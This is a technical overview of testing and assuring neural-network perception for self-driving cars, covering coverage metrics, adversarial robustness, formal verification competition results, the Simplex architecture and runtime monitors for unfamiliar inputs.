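Sekhon credits Sun and colleagues with showing that 25 random inputs can activate close to 100% of a network's neurons. In Sekhon's own experiments, two inputs were enough to do this in LeNet-1, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, but many errors were still undetected. Ten random inputs, however, activated an average of only 30.5% of neurons across three versions of LeNet.

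*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) measured coverage on complete test sets. With a threshold of 0, the 10,000 standard digit images activated every neuron in LeNet-1 but only 91% of those in the larger LeNet-4. A test set of 7,386 images activated 68% of the neurons in a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway. Perhaps no realistic image activates the remaining neurons, in which case testers could never reach 100%.

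Full neuron coverage is therefore trivial to reach for some networks and possibly out of reach for others. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. With the same 10,000 images, LeNet-1's coverage drops from 100% at a threshold of 0 to 24% at a threshold of 0.75. A stopping rule of "80% neuron coverage" means little unless the testers fix the threshold in advance and can justify it.

### Whether higher coverage finds more errors

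Early studies supported neuron coverage by showing that it rose when researchers expanded a test set with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network fail. Chen and colleagues checked whether adding ordinary images would raise it as much. A set of 5,000 ordinary photos gave a k-multisection neuron coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photos raised it to 64.5%.

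They then compared test sets of equal size on nine networks. Two of these, Dave and Chauffeur, predict steering from driving images, while the others classify images or spoken words. For each network and type of alteration, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs with varying shares of altered ones. For the driving networks, they altered images by blocking parts of the view or changing the light, much as in metamorphic testing. The table shows how strongly coverage correlated with the share of altered images, where 1 means the two always rise together.

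| Measure | Dave, view blocked | Dave, light changed | Chauffeur, view blocked | Chauffeur, light changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.19 | −0.86 | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| k-multisection coverage | −0.03 | −0.43 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.43 | −0.67 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Surprise coverage | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

A team that chose test sets for Dave by neuron coverage would tend to pick those with fewer changes of light, when it would want more. Surprise coverage did much better, and correlated similarly strongly with the share of wrong outputs for both networks. This is the most favourable result for any of these measures on driving networks.

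But the result did not carry over to unaltered driving images, where the correlation with the share of errors was between −0.06 and 0.10 for every measure, including surprise coverage. On unaltered inputs, no measure reached a moderate correlation, which Chen and colleagues define as 0.4, for any of the nine networks. They point out that such inputs cause few errors, so the test sets hardly differ in their share of errors. Chauffeur is an extreme case. Its stated accuracy of 99.94% implies an average of 0.6 errors per 1,000 images, too few for any measure to predict much. Dave is a fairer test because it made nearly 100 errors per set, but the correlations were still close to zero.

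Surprise coverage also depends on an upper limit on surprise, above which testers discard images as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues initially discarded no images. When they lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising 10% of images for one photo classifier, a correlation changed from 0.71 to −0.86. They did not repeat this check on the driving networks, and they found no guidance on how to set the limit.

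In a smaller trial, sign-sign coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial images in a test set. This result is easy to overstate as evidence against coverage. It comes from one photo classifier and one way of producing adversarial images, and it does not show how coverage relates to the number of faults found.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested five image classifiers, grouped misclassified images with similar features, and counted each group as one fault. For example, 120 images in which a classifier missed a person pushing a bicycle at dusk might count as one fault. The researchers found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults in sets of natural images. The grouping is an estimate, since similar-looking errors can have different causes, but it comes closer to what testers care about than counting altered images does.

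They had more success with geometric diversity, which needs no access to the network under test. A separate, ready-made network turns each image into a list of features, and the diversity of a test set is

G = det(V·Vᵀ)

where each row of V holds the features of one image. With two images whose features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. If the second image has the features (0.8, 0.6), it resembles the first more closely and G falls to 0.36. Diversity was positively correlated with faults, and a carmaker could calculate it for a network whose supplier keeps the internals secret. It takes no account of danger, however. A varied collection of empty roads could score higher than a set of similar street scenes with children in them.

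### Replies from the defenders

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, accept much of the criticism. They argue that neuron coverage is too coarse, while very fine measures require huge numbers of tests that trigger almost the same behaviour. Instead, they identify the neurons in each layer that contribute most to a decision and join them into a path. They group similar paths from the training images, then measure how far the test images follow new ones. Masking the neurons on these paths changed 98.9% of the network's decisions on average, so the paths seem to matter. On four data sets, the measure could distinguish test sets of equal size with different numbers of natural errors. Earlier measures lacked this type of evidence, but it comes from the measure's inventors and concerns classifiers, which produce one label per input, whereas a pedestrian detector has to find several people in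 the same image.

Sun and colleagues defend coverage as a guide for generating tests. They searched for inputs that would raise sign-sign coverage in ten digit classifiers and reached 87% to 100% coverage. Of the resulting test pairs, 6% to 19% were adversarial. But they also looked for the smallest possible change to each image, which is a good way to find adversarial examples regardless of coverage. Chen and colleagues cite a preliminary study that suggests searching for adversarial examples directly may contribute more to finding errors than coverage does.

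A more recent proposal, Neural Coverage (NLC), appeared in 2023 and looks at each layer as a whole. For a layer with m neurons, it is

NLC = (1/m²) · Σ_i Σ_j |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j, a measure of how their activations vary together. The total for the network is the sum over its layers. The measure needs no threshold, and its inventors reported that it outperformed earlier ones.

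Kim and colleagues show that the layer-wise measure fails as a stopping rule, because adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did. The measure's inventors ignore tests that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives 25 and then 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100 and stays there. In experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot tell how close they are to finishing. Two members of the review team had earlier helped to invent surprise coverage, a rival measure, but this does not affect the arithmetic. Kim and colleagues agree that the layer-wise measure could still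 help a program generate new tests.

### What engineers can claim from coverage

Each result supports a fairly narrow claim about the example car or a similar steering network:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| 100% MC/DC of the brake rule | Every condition in the rule can change the braking decision by itself |
| Full pairwise coverage of operating conditions | No pair of listed values is absent from the tests |
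| 100% neuron coverage | Every neuron has exceeded the chosen threshold at least once |
| Low boundary coverage | The tests rarely push neurons beyond their training range |
| High surprise coverage | The tests range from familiar to unusual inputs, as the network's activations reflect them |
| A pass in every fog test | This artificial fog changes the steering by no more than the tolerance on these images |

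The MC/DC result is the most useful of these for a safety argument because engineers can compare the brake rule with its specification. Low boundary coverage can be a helpful warning that the test images closely resemble the training images. Usman and colleagues found values below 6% on all five networks they measured, which suggests that this is true of the standard test images.

None of these studies shows that higher coverage leads to fewer failures in traffic. Even the experiments on Dave and Chauffeur only compared steering outputs on recorded images, where no car could drift out of its lane or correct itself in the next frame. A direct test would take several test sets of equal size but different coverage, retrain a copy of the network on the errors each set reveals, and compare how the copies drive in the same traffic. The closest evidence so far is a study, cited by Aghababaeyan and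 colleagues, in which networks retrained on inputs chosen to raise coverage were no more robust to adversarial attacks.

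## Robustness to small changes of the input

Engineers call a network robust if it keeps working when something changes, but they may mean any of four kinds of change. A bit may flip in the computer's memory. Noise or bad weather may degrade the image. Someone may choose the small change to the input that does the most damage. Or the car may meet a situation unlike anything in the training data.

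A network can cope with one kind of input change and fail at another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for German traffic signs that classified 96% of German test images correctly but only 82% of Chinese ones, even after its developers had removed the Chinese signs with no German equivalent. Developers usually handle such out-of-distribution inputs with a separate monitor, because tests with faults, weather or tiny changes do not cover them.

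### Flipping bits on purpose

Fault injection tests how well a network tolerates hardware faults by deliberately causing them. Engineers run the network on a set of images and record its outputs. They then flip one bit in a parameter or an intermediate value, run the same images again and compare the outputs. After thousands of repetitions, they can estimate what share of flips makes the network miss a pedestrian it had previously detected.

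The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. If a parameter of 0.5 is stored in 32 bits, as on many computers, flipping the last bit changes it to 0.50000006, which is harmless. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can outweigh every other number in the layer. Engineers can guard against this with error-correcting memory, or with software that rejects activations far outside the range seen in training. They can then repeat the injections to check that the protection works.

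How long a fault lasts also matters. A flipped bit in a camera image is gone by the next frame, so the example car travels at most about 1.4 metres further before braking. A flipped bit in a stored parameter affects every frame until the software reloads the network.

Fault injection suits neural networks well because it doesn't require understanding how the network works. But it compares the network's output with faults to its output without them, so a pedestrian the network misses even without faults never counts as an error.

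### Noise and weather

The established method for cameras is environmental stress testing. Engineers heat, cool, shake and spray the camera and check that its images stay within tolerance. If a learned component uses those images, they also have to run the network on images recorded under stress, because a camera with a slightly misted lens might pass its test and still cause the network to miss several pedestrians. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that physical conditions can make a sensor's data misleading even when the sensor has no fault. For example, lens flare can distort a video image, and manhole covers can cause spurious radar reflections.

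Corruption benchmarks are the ML-specific counterpart. A program adds noise, blur, fog, snow or frost to labelled test images, often at five strengths, and testers compare the results with those on the clean images:

relative score = (average score over all corruptions and strengths) / (score on clean images)

Suppose the example network detects 90% of pedestrian appearances in clean images, 85% in artificial rain, 80% in fog and 30% against a low sun. The average under corruption is 65%, so the relative score is 0.72. A network that detects 90% in clean images and 65% in each of the three conditions has the same score, but it would be much safer when driving west in the evening. Engineers therefore need the result for each condition and how often that condition occurs in the operational design domain.

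These benchmarks take little work to build because the original labels remain valid after the corruption. Like metamorphic tests, they depend on how realistic the artificial weather is. They also use typical disturbances, so a good score does not show how the network responds to an unusually harmful one.

### Searching for the worst change

Adversarial examples, which some of the coverage studies used, have a formal definition. Let x be an image that the network f classifies correctly, and ε the largest permitted change to any value in it. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if

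‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

provided the change is too small to alter the correct answer. The symbol ‖x′ − x‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value. The network is locally robust at x if no such image exists, or in other words if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Images usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction such as 2/255. At that limit, each value can stay the same or move up or down by one or two steps, which gives five possible settings. A colour image of 52 × 52 pixels contains 8,112 values, so there are about 10⁵⁶⁷⁰ possible images, far too many to test one by one.

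Adversarial testing searches for small input changes that cause errors. For an image containing a pedestrian, a program uses the network's gradients to calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would lower the pedestrian score. It changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score, keeps the changes within a set limit, and repeats. If the network no longer detects the pedestrian, the search has found a real error, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the altered image.

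An adversarial example may exist even if the search finds none, because the search moves toward lower scores and can stop at a local minimum when a much lower one exists elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues' competition includes 60 tasks, some of which contain counterexamples that the designers hid from this kind of search. A simple tool that relied on it found none of them, whereas the winning tool found 45.

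### A proof with intervals

Formal verification tries to determine whether a network's output is acceptable for every permitted input. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the task as showing that every input in a set X leads to an output in a set A. For the example car, X could contain all images within 2/255 of a given picture, and A all outputs that report the pedestrian in it.

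The simplest method follows ranges of values through the network. Take a toy network with two inputs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), y = 2·h1 − h2

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and each may vary by up to 0.1. We want to prove that y always exceeds 0.5.

- x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1.
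- x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 therefore both lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and so do h1 and h2.
- The smallest possible y is 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4, and the largest is 2 × 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.6.

The calculation fails to prove the claim, although the claim is true. Both neurons stay positive, so y equals 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = x1 − 3·x2, which ranges from 0.6 to 1.4. The calculated interval for y is too wide because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent. y could equal 0.4 only if x1 were 0.9 in one neuron and 1.1 in the other.

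Interval bounds may be too wide, but they include every possible output. A proof of robustness based on them is therefore valid, but a model may still be robust when the proof fails.

Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges makes the bounds tighter. Dividing x1 at 1.0 almost works, but the lower half only gives y ≥ 0.5, and the claim is that y exceeds 0.5. One more cut completes the proof:

| Range of x1 | Range of h1 and of h2 | Lower bound on y |
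|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.8 to 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 to 1.0 | 0.85 to 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.6 |

An image has thousands of inputs, so splitting their ranges quickly becomes impractical. The best tools carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, which would have produced x1 − 3·x2 here without any splitting. Neurons whose input could be either positive or negative are harder to handle. A tool can enclose the output of such a neuron between straight lines, which loses some precision, or examine the positive and negative cases separately. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

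### Why no fast method is known

Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a claim is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A network can represent this puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron

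ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Every condition gets a neuron of this kind, and further neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A tool that could quickly verify any network could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. Ladner and colleagues included 100 random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, encoded in this way, and four tools solved all of them.

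### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, so it also works for networks that are too large for verification tools. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half. The majority answer then stays the same for every image within a distance of

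R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance here is the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 give R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. One value in the image may change by more than half its range. But if all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image change equally, each may change by only 0.0015, less than half a brightness step.

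The guarantee is also statistical, because p is estimated from a sample. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 noisy copies, even if the network gives the same answer on all of them. At ten frames a second, the example car would have to run its network almost 7,000 times a second. The guarantee applies to the vote, so a car that runs the network once per frame does not have it.

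For object detectors, robustness guarantees must cover each object's position as well as its class. *LipSSD* (2026) describes median smoothing, which gives guarantees for both the class and the coordinates of the box around the object. The paper's own method instead limits how strongly parts of a detector can react to a change in the image. The paper measures whether this makes attacks less successful, but offers no guarantee.

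### What the tools can prove

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which verification tools try to prove or refute claims about neural networks within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. The July 2026 contest ranked 13 tools on 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

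The winner's results on five sets show how much the difficulty varies:

| Network | Size | Permitted change | Average time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Ranges of flight data | 2 minutes | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 1 to 15 per pixel value | 8 minutes | 0 proved, 36 refuted, 9 open |
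| Small object detector | 52 × 52 pixel images | Limited changes to the image | 5 minutes | 66 proved, 6 open |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Camera movements of, for example, 0.01 mm | 3.5 minutes | 93 proved, 6 refuted, 1 open |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all of them | 20 minutes | 18 proved |

The traffic-sign networks did badly. Most of their parameters are +1 or −1, which saves computing power. The organisers of this set tested three images on each of three networks, with five limits on the size of the change per image, apparently measured in brightness steps. These 45 tests produced 36 counterexamples, at most five per image, so at least eight of the nine images had one. The sample is very small, and the report does not describe any training to resist such changes. However, two of the networks recognised over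 95% of ordinary German test images.

The detector is closer to the example car's network, and 66 proofs out of 72 is impressive. However, the images are so small that an adult 19 metres away would be about 7 pixels tall if the camera had a vertical field of view of 40 degrees. The proofs show that at least one box still reports the same object, but they don't rule out false detections of pedestrians elsewhere in the image. The detector was also trained partly on adversarial examples, and the winning tool's own team proposed the set. *LipSSD* describes formal verification as "not yet applicable to large detection models". *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) also calls building driving networks that are easy to verify an open problem.

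VGG-16 was the largest network in the contest. The 18 proofs for it show that tools can prove some claims about networks of this size. However, changes to one pixel are much easier to analyse than changes to all of them, and the published result does not give separate counts for the two.

A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. On a set of image transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while the winner reported 123. Under the rules, a proof counts unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the score does not establish that all 200 proofs are correct. On an adaptive cruise control set of 50 tasks, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples, so the two must have disagreed on at least one task. Neither lost points, probably because the rules allow for rounding by tolerating counterexamples that miss the required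 output by up to 0.0001. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in the design and code of earlier certifiers. The competition's organisers want tools to eventually supply proofs along with their answers.

### From a stable answer to a safe car

Someone might use local robustness as safety evidence by arguing that the network is right on the test images, that its answers stay the same for all nearby images, and that the images on the road will be near the tested ones. If all three claims are true, the network will be right on the road.

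But a stable answer can still be wrong, as with metamorphic tests, and stability can make a missed detection more dangerous. When a car creeps towards a crossing, successive camera frames are almost identical. A miss caused by an unlucky pattern of sensor noise will probably be gone in the next frame, but a stable miss will persist. Researchers can avoid counting stable errors as successes by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the answer is both correct and provably stable.

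The assumption that road images will be close to the tested ones is even weaker. A person would hardly notice a picture shifted by one pixel, but where a white sleeve with a brightness of 200 meets a dark coat with a brightness of 40, the shift changes a pixel's value by 160, which is 20 times the 8 allowed by a limit of 8/255. Dusk, rain and a turn of the pedestrian's body change the image far more.

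A tiny change can remove a person from an image. Suppose a pedestrian at night has a brightness of 60 out of 255 and the road behind has 64. If each pixel may change by up to ε = 2/255 of the full range, both can become 62, which leaves a uniform grey. A robust network must still report a pedestrian in that image, but the same image could show an empty road, where the network must report none. No network can do both, so engineers have to consider the contrast of real scenes when they choose ε.

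Robustness may also cost accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers that researchers trained specifically to make robustness provable. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, they trained the same design for two limits:

| Limit used in training and proof | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and provably stable | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
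| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Losing 26 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images would be a poor trade for stability in a pedestrian detector. The figures come from one training method and tiny photos, so they don't show how large the loss would be for a driving network. Some of the apparent weakness may also come from the tools. A wider version of the network trained for 2/255 had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, but the tool left 14.3% of its images undecided. If all the undecided images were stable, the wider network would score higher, with 74.6% against 72.6%.

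### Proofs about realistic changes and moving cars

Engineers can answer the objection about pixel distance by formally verifying the network against more realistic changes, such as a brighter scene. To represent the brighter scene, they can add the same amount b to every pixel and let b range from 0 to 0.2. They build this formula into the front of the network, so the verification tool has to handle one variable instead of thousands.

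The competition includes several attempts of this kind. The indoor recognition tasks describe camera movement, but only over extremely short distances, such as 0.01 mm either side of a point. The example car travels 1.39 metres between frames, so covering that distance would take nearly 70,000 of these 0.02 mm ranges end to end.

Other tasks use a generative network to turn a few variables into an image. In one set, the generator produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the tool has to show that a second network estimates the distance correctly. The winner proved 8 of the 21 claims and refuted 12. In another set, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway, which resembles lane keeping. The controller uses an image generated from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two variables for appearance. The winner proved 59 claims that the steering stays close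 to a simpler formula and refuted one other. Such proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so they do not apply to a person pushing a bicycle if the generator cannot produce that image.

The objection that a stable answer may be wrong calls for a proof about the vehicle's behaviour over time. For emergency braking, Rueß and Burton write the goal as

EB(S) ⊆ S

where S is a set of safe states and EB the effect of the braking function. From any state in S, braking must lead to another state in S. Small errors by the network are acceptable as long as the car never leaves the set.

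Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied this kind of reasoning to a highway car with a neural controller. They proved that their model of the car avoids collisions in a single lane, with cars ahead or behind, for a trip of any length and with varying reaction times and braking forces. They also found inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator, and many counterexamples that pointed to problems in the simulated training environment. A robustness test on single images could not have found these. The proof covers only the control of the car, so, like the RSS rule, it still depends on correct perception.

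## Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs

A proof that a car avoids collisions as long as its perception is correct does not cover perception failures on the road. Engineers therefore add software that checks the learned component while the car is driving. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes such monitors as a way to tolerate faults during operation when developers cannot prevent or remove enough of them beforehand. Established monitors check for broken parts and conflicts between sensors, while ML-specific monitors check for low confidence and out-of-distribution inputs.

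### Detecting a fault in time

A safety mechanism detects a fault and brings the vehicle to a safe state before the fault can cause harm:

detection time + reaction time < time until the harm can no longer be prevented

Suppose a driverless car with the example car's speed and brakes is 30 metres from a pedestrian when its camera fails. The car travels almost 3 metres while the brakes respond and another 12 metres before it stops, which leaves the software about 1.1 seconds to detect the failure and command braking. The mechanism works here because it needs only 0.2 seconds to detect two missing frames.

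Engineers rate a mechanism by its diagnostic coverage:

coverage = (rate of dangerous failures it detects) / (rate of all dangerous failures)

If a camera has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours and the software detects 90 of them, coverage is 90%. ISO 26262 treats 60% as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high. The calculation requires a list of failures and their rates, which a camera supplier can provide. But checks for missing images and corrupted memory don't detect when a working network overlooks a pedestrian.

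Plausibility checks can detect some of these misses by comparing signals that should agree. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of comparing a distance measured by lidar with one from a stereo camera. It also mentions more complex monitors that enforce a set of equations such as RSS. The method in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) monitors two object lists, one from a learned camera system and the other from a learned lidar system.

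If the lidar network detects an object 18 metres ahead and the camera network detects nothing, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. A car that brakes whenever either network detects an obstacle will also brake for the false alarms of both. If both networks miss the same person, they will not disagree, so the value of the check depends on how independent their errors are.

### Keeping AI out of the safety function

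In the Simplex architecture, a simple, verified component limits a complex one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. Engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a paper for the ESREL safety conference, that such architectures can often keep AI from being safety-critical. Developers who insist that the AI itself be safe have to use only types of AI they can assure, or discard every output that a monitor doesn't accept, including outputs better than a conventional program's. But developers usually use AI mainly for reasons other than safety. In a car, for example, AI can make adaptive cruise control smoother while a separate function,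 based on lidar or radar and simple rules, prevents collisions. If the AI then behaves oddly, the car brakes unnecessarily, which is a reliability problem and much easier to tolerate than a safety problem.

They describe two ways to add AI to an existing system. If the system already has an independent safety function, engineers only need to show that the AI cannot interfere with it. If safety is part of the ordinary control logic, that logic becomes the backup, and engineers must show three things:

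- The monitor detects that the system is leaving its permitted limits, and switches to the old logic before the state is unsafe.
- The old logic can avoid an unsafe state from that point.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old logic to fail.

Winther and Fredriksen prefer the independent safety function because the backup arrangement works only if the system changes slowly enough to allow a switch in time. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) also puts using AI safely ahead of making the AI itself safe.

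The argument is persuasive for a chemical plant, where a pressure gauge can trigger a shutdown. In traffic, the checker has to perceive the scene before it can tell whether the car is in danger. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, explain that an autonomous vehicle's model of its surroundings usually comes from learned perception, and they outline a view that nobody can assure the accuracy of this perception. A checker that uses the same model will miss the same pedestrian as the component it checks. Adding a second network to the checker doesn't solve the problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the checker needs more assurance than the learned sensor it guards, so keeping machine learning out of the checker is reasonable.

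In the example car, the network is part of the safety function, so following Winther and Fredriksen's advice would mean adding another sensor, as would meeting the broader requirement to detect all obstacles.

### A checker with its own perception

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, built such a checker. It uses a geometric lidar program that separates obstacles from the ground by the angles between neighbouring laser points, and it does not try to identify them. They derived a bound of the form

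y ≥ a·x + b

where x is the distance to an obstacle, y its height, and a and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. If an obstacle satisfies the bound and the paper's other conditions, the program detects it. The car can then stop for every stationary obstacle of a given height if its speed stays below

v = √((A·L)² + 2·A·D) − A·L

where A is its deceleration, L the delay and D the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, with obstacles at least 0.75 metres high, the limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This allows a delay of only 0.01 seconds, although they measured a worst case of nearly 0.05 seconds for the computing alone. Adding that and 0.2 seconds for the brakes lowers the limit to about 58 km/h, still above the example car's speed. Someone who has fallen in the road may be less than 0.75 metres high, however, and the car would have to drive more slowly to guarantee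 stopping for them.

Bansal and colleagues also ran the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contained 7,565 obstacle appearances that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the program had detected them all. In 153 cases the labelled box was too large or misplaced, and in 10 the program had split an obstacle into pieces. This is strong evidence for such a simple program, although its developers judged the doubtful cases themselves.

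The checker can only brake, and it brakes too often. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car whose driving network had missed an obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The obstacle was not in the car's path, but the car completed only one of ten runs with the geometric checker. When the checker also received lane boundaries from the network, the car completed seven. There were no collisions in either set of runs.

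The improvement depends on correct lane boundaries. If they are wrong, the checker may place an obstacle from the car's own lane in the next lane and release the throttle instead of braking. The paper treats lane detection as independent of obstacle detection, but in the experiment the same end-to-end model did both, so sun glare might disrupt both. A more important limitation for the example car is that the guarantee does not cover road users who cross its path, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The paper calls this an open problem.

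### Confidence and disagreement

A network's confidence scores are calibrated if

P(correct | score = p) = p

for every p, so that 800 of 1,000 detections with a score of 0.8 are real pedestrians. Networks are often overconfident. Developers can correct this by dividing the raw score z by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

T is chosen using labelled images that were not used to train the network. With z = 4, the confidence is 0.98 for T = 1 and 0.88 for T = 2. Changing T does not change the ranking of the detections, so a wrong detection that scored higher than a right one still does.

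Calibration ensures that confidence scores match accuracy only on average, and only for images like those used to choose T. A network that gives every detection a score of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding the errors. If the network misses a pedestrian entirely, a monitor has no confidence score to check.

An ensemble compares the outputs of several networks, as DeepXplore does, but while the car is driving. Developers usually train the networks from different random starting values. If five networks give the same place in an image pedestrian scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, their disagreement is a useful warning. But as in testing, the networks can all make the same error, which comparing them won't reveal. Bansal and colleagues (2026) note that such estimates of uncertainty can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic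 safety guarantee. Running five networks also takes about five times the computing power of running one.

### Distance from the training data

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual an input is. One method that Zimmermann and colleagues tested uses the distance between the network's activations for a new image and the fifth-nearest set of activations stored from the training images. Developers set an alarm threshold using familiar images, for example so that 5% of them exceed it. This fixes the false-alarm rate for similar images but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar images the detector will find, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything the training data lacks.

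Conformal prediction makes the threshold more rigorous. Developers calculate a score for n examples that the network did not train on, sort the scores and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If this value is q, a new example satisfies

P(score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

The score can be an input's distance from the training data, in which case α limits the false-alarm rate. It can also be the network's error. Suppose developers measure the network's error in estimating the distance to each of 999 pedestrians and choose α = 0.05. The 950th-smallest error is 1.8 metres. When the network estimates that a pedestrian is 20 metres away, the car can use the range from 18.2 to 21.8 metres. Such ranges will contain the true distance at least 95% of the time.

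This holds for any network, though a bad one produces wide ranges. It requires the new example to be exchangeable with the 999 others, meaning that every order of the 1,000 would have been equally likely. Successive video frames and unfamiliar scenes violate this requirement. The 95% is also an average over all driving conditions. If 90% of the pedestrians appear by day, the range could be right 99% of the time by day and only 59% at dusk.

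### The arithmetic of rare events

A detector that finds 95% of unfamiliar frames and raises false alarms on only 5% of familiar ones can still raise too many false alarms for use in a car. At 10 frames a second, the example car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If 1 in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the detector finds about 3 of the 3.6 unfamiliar frames each hour. It also raises an alarm on 5% of the other 35,996, which is about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

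The share of alarms that are true is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of unfamiliar frames, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here it is 0.19%, or about one alarm in 530. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to less than 0.01%. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an assumption, but the problem persists at much higher values. If 1 frame in 100 were unfamiliar, there would still be about five false alarms for every true one.

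Combining frames may greatly reduce false alarms. If the monitor requires five alarms in a row, and false alarms in different frames are independent, the chance that five given frames all produce one is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. The driver would then get a false alarm about once every 90 hours. An unfamiliar scene that stays in view for five frames would still trigger the monitor 77% of the time. The alarm would come 0.4 seconds and 5.6 metres later than a single-frame alarm.

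However, false alarms in successive frames are unlikely to be independent. If an odd shop front causes one, it will probably cause another in the next frame. The same 1,800 false alarms could come from 60 shop fronts that each stay in view for three seconds. Waiting for five frames would then leave 60 false alarms an hour. The wait would also miss every unfamiliar object that appears for less than half a second.

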